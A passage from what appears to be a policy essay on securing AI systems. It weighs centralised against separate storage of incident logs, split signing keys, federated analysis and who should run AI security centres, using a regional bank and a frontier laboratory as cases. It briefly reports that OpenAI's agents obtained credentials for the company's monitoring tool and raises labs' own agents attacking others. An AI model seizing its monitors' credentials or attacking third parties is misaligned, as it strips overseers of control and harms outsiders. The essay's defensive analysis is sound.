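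The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges this danger in its plan. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, which a spy could steal, so the federation proposes an isolated facility that can withstand attacks by hostile states. Banerjee and Aarne describe the strongest such attacks as involving 1,000 people over several years and a budget of nearly $1 billion, at least six times the proposed centre's annual budget. The federation accepts that the centre shouldn't hold the weights if nobody can build a secure enough facility.

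Centralising can still reduce average losses. Suppose 50 companies store their own logs and each has a 2% chance of a breach every year. On average, one company loses its logs each year. If a central body holds all the logs and has a 1% chance of a breach, the average loss falls to half a company's logs a year. But there is a 1% chance of losing all 50 companies' logs at once, which would almost never happen with independent systems. If holding all the logs in one place attracts enough attackers to push the chance of a breach above 2%, the average loss is also higher than with separate storage.

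Separate centres aren't fully independent if they all rely on one vendor, as CrowdStrike's customers found. Even so, a central body should avoid holding anything it doesn't need. Three measures can help:

| Measure | What a thief at the centre can't do | Where it has worked | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split keys | Release a malicious update | The internet's naming system | Several people must be available in an emergency |
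| Federated analysis | Read members' logs | Monitoring of medicines | Finds only what the centre asks about |
| Separate finders and releasers | Change the software it has found flaws in | Ordinary vulnerability disclosure | Handing work over takes time |

With split keys, the centre, the developer and an outside auditor could each hold a key, and all three would have to sign each update. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, has used a similar arrangement since 2010. At least three of seven trusted volunteers must take part before staff can use the system's master signing key. However, extra signatures add little protection if the other signers approve whatever the centre sends them.

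In federated analysis, described earlier, members search their own logs for the centre. The US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel system uses this approach to look for side effects of medicines. Insurers and healthcare organisations keep their patient records, run the agency's queries and return mostly summary results.

Members can even hide their individual counts from the centre. Suppose three banks search for a new attack and find 4, 0 and 7 cases. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 52, 19 and 33, the banks might send the centre 75, −19 and −45. The centre adds these to get the correct total, 11, without learning any bank's count. Employers in Boston used related methods to measure the pay gap between men and women without revealing their payrolls. With this method, though, the centre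 can't tell which banks need help, and someone still has to read the text of a new attack before anyone can search for it.

Ordinary vulnerability disclosure already separates those who find flaws from those who release updates. CERT/CC learns about unfixed flaws but doesn't hold the software makers' signing keys. An AI centre could likewise test a patch and leave its release to the developer. An intruder at the centre could still learn about unfixed flaws, so the centre should delete attack samples after testing.

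This separation wouldn't remove the conflict of interest at an intelligence agency, which may prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it for spying. The US government has a process for weighing such cases, but a company that reports a flaw can't be sure of the outcome.

A central body can also abuse its position without being hacked. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of powerful AI and argues that security measures should also distribute some of that power. His concern is reasonable, since the Commerce Department decided in June which organisations could use Mythos. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". A body that gives warnings therefore shouldn't also decide who gets access to models.

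### A regional bank and a frontier laboratory

Suppose a regional bank has an assistant built on a hosted model and a credit-scoring model that it trained itself. A frontier laboratory develops the hosted model and serves it to millions of people. They need outside help with different jobs:

| Function | Regional bank | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Alone for its tools and its credit model; the developer monitors the hosted model | Alone for the models it hosts |
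| Stopping an attack | Alone, by cutting permissions | Alone |
| Investigating a new attack | With the developer or a shared centre | Alone, except when its own agents are the suspects |
| Writing a patch | Alone for permissions, instructions and the credit model | Alone |
| Testing a patch | Its own cases alone; skilled attackers from a shared centre | Mostly alone, with customers testing their variants |
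| Learning about attacks elsewhere | Shared centre | Shared centre |
| Intelligence on foreign states | Summaries through its ISAC | Government |

The bank should train staff in its existing security operations centre. If the bank sees one new AI attack a year, a separate team would have almost nothing to do and get little practice. A shared centre for 200 such banks would see about four a week, enough to keep its specialists busy. If the shared centre cost $5 million a year, each bank would pay $25,000.

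The bank can't leave its credit-scoring model to that centre, because only the bank has the training data and loan records. If someone poisons the data so that the model approves certain fraudulent applications, the bank's own staff have to notice and retrain it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosts, companies that deploy AI and users each to secure the systems they control. Under that rule, the bank would be responsible for its credit model and for the assistant's permissions.

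The laboratory needs its own centre, because only the laboratory can see all the traffic to its hosted model and change the model's weights. The centre's credentials must be out of reach of the systems it monitors, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool. The centre also needs the authority to pause a test without the approval of the team running it.

Even a well-run laboratory can't see extraction campaigns on its competitors' services or know what foreign intelligence agencies are planning. It also shouldn't be the only investigator when its own AI agents attack someone. An independent body such as METR can investigate such attacks, but so far METR has had to negotiate access with each company.
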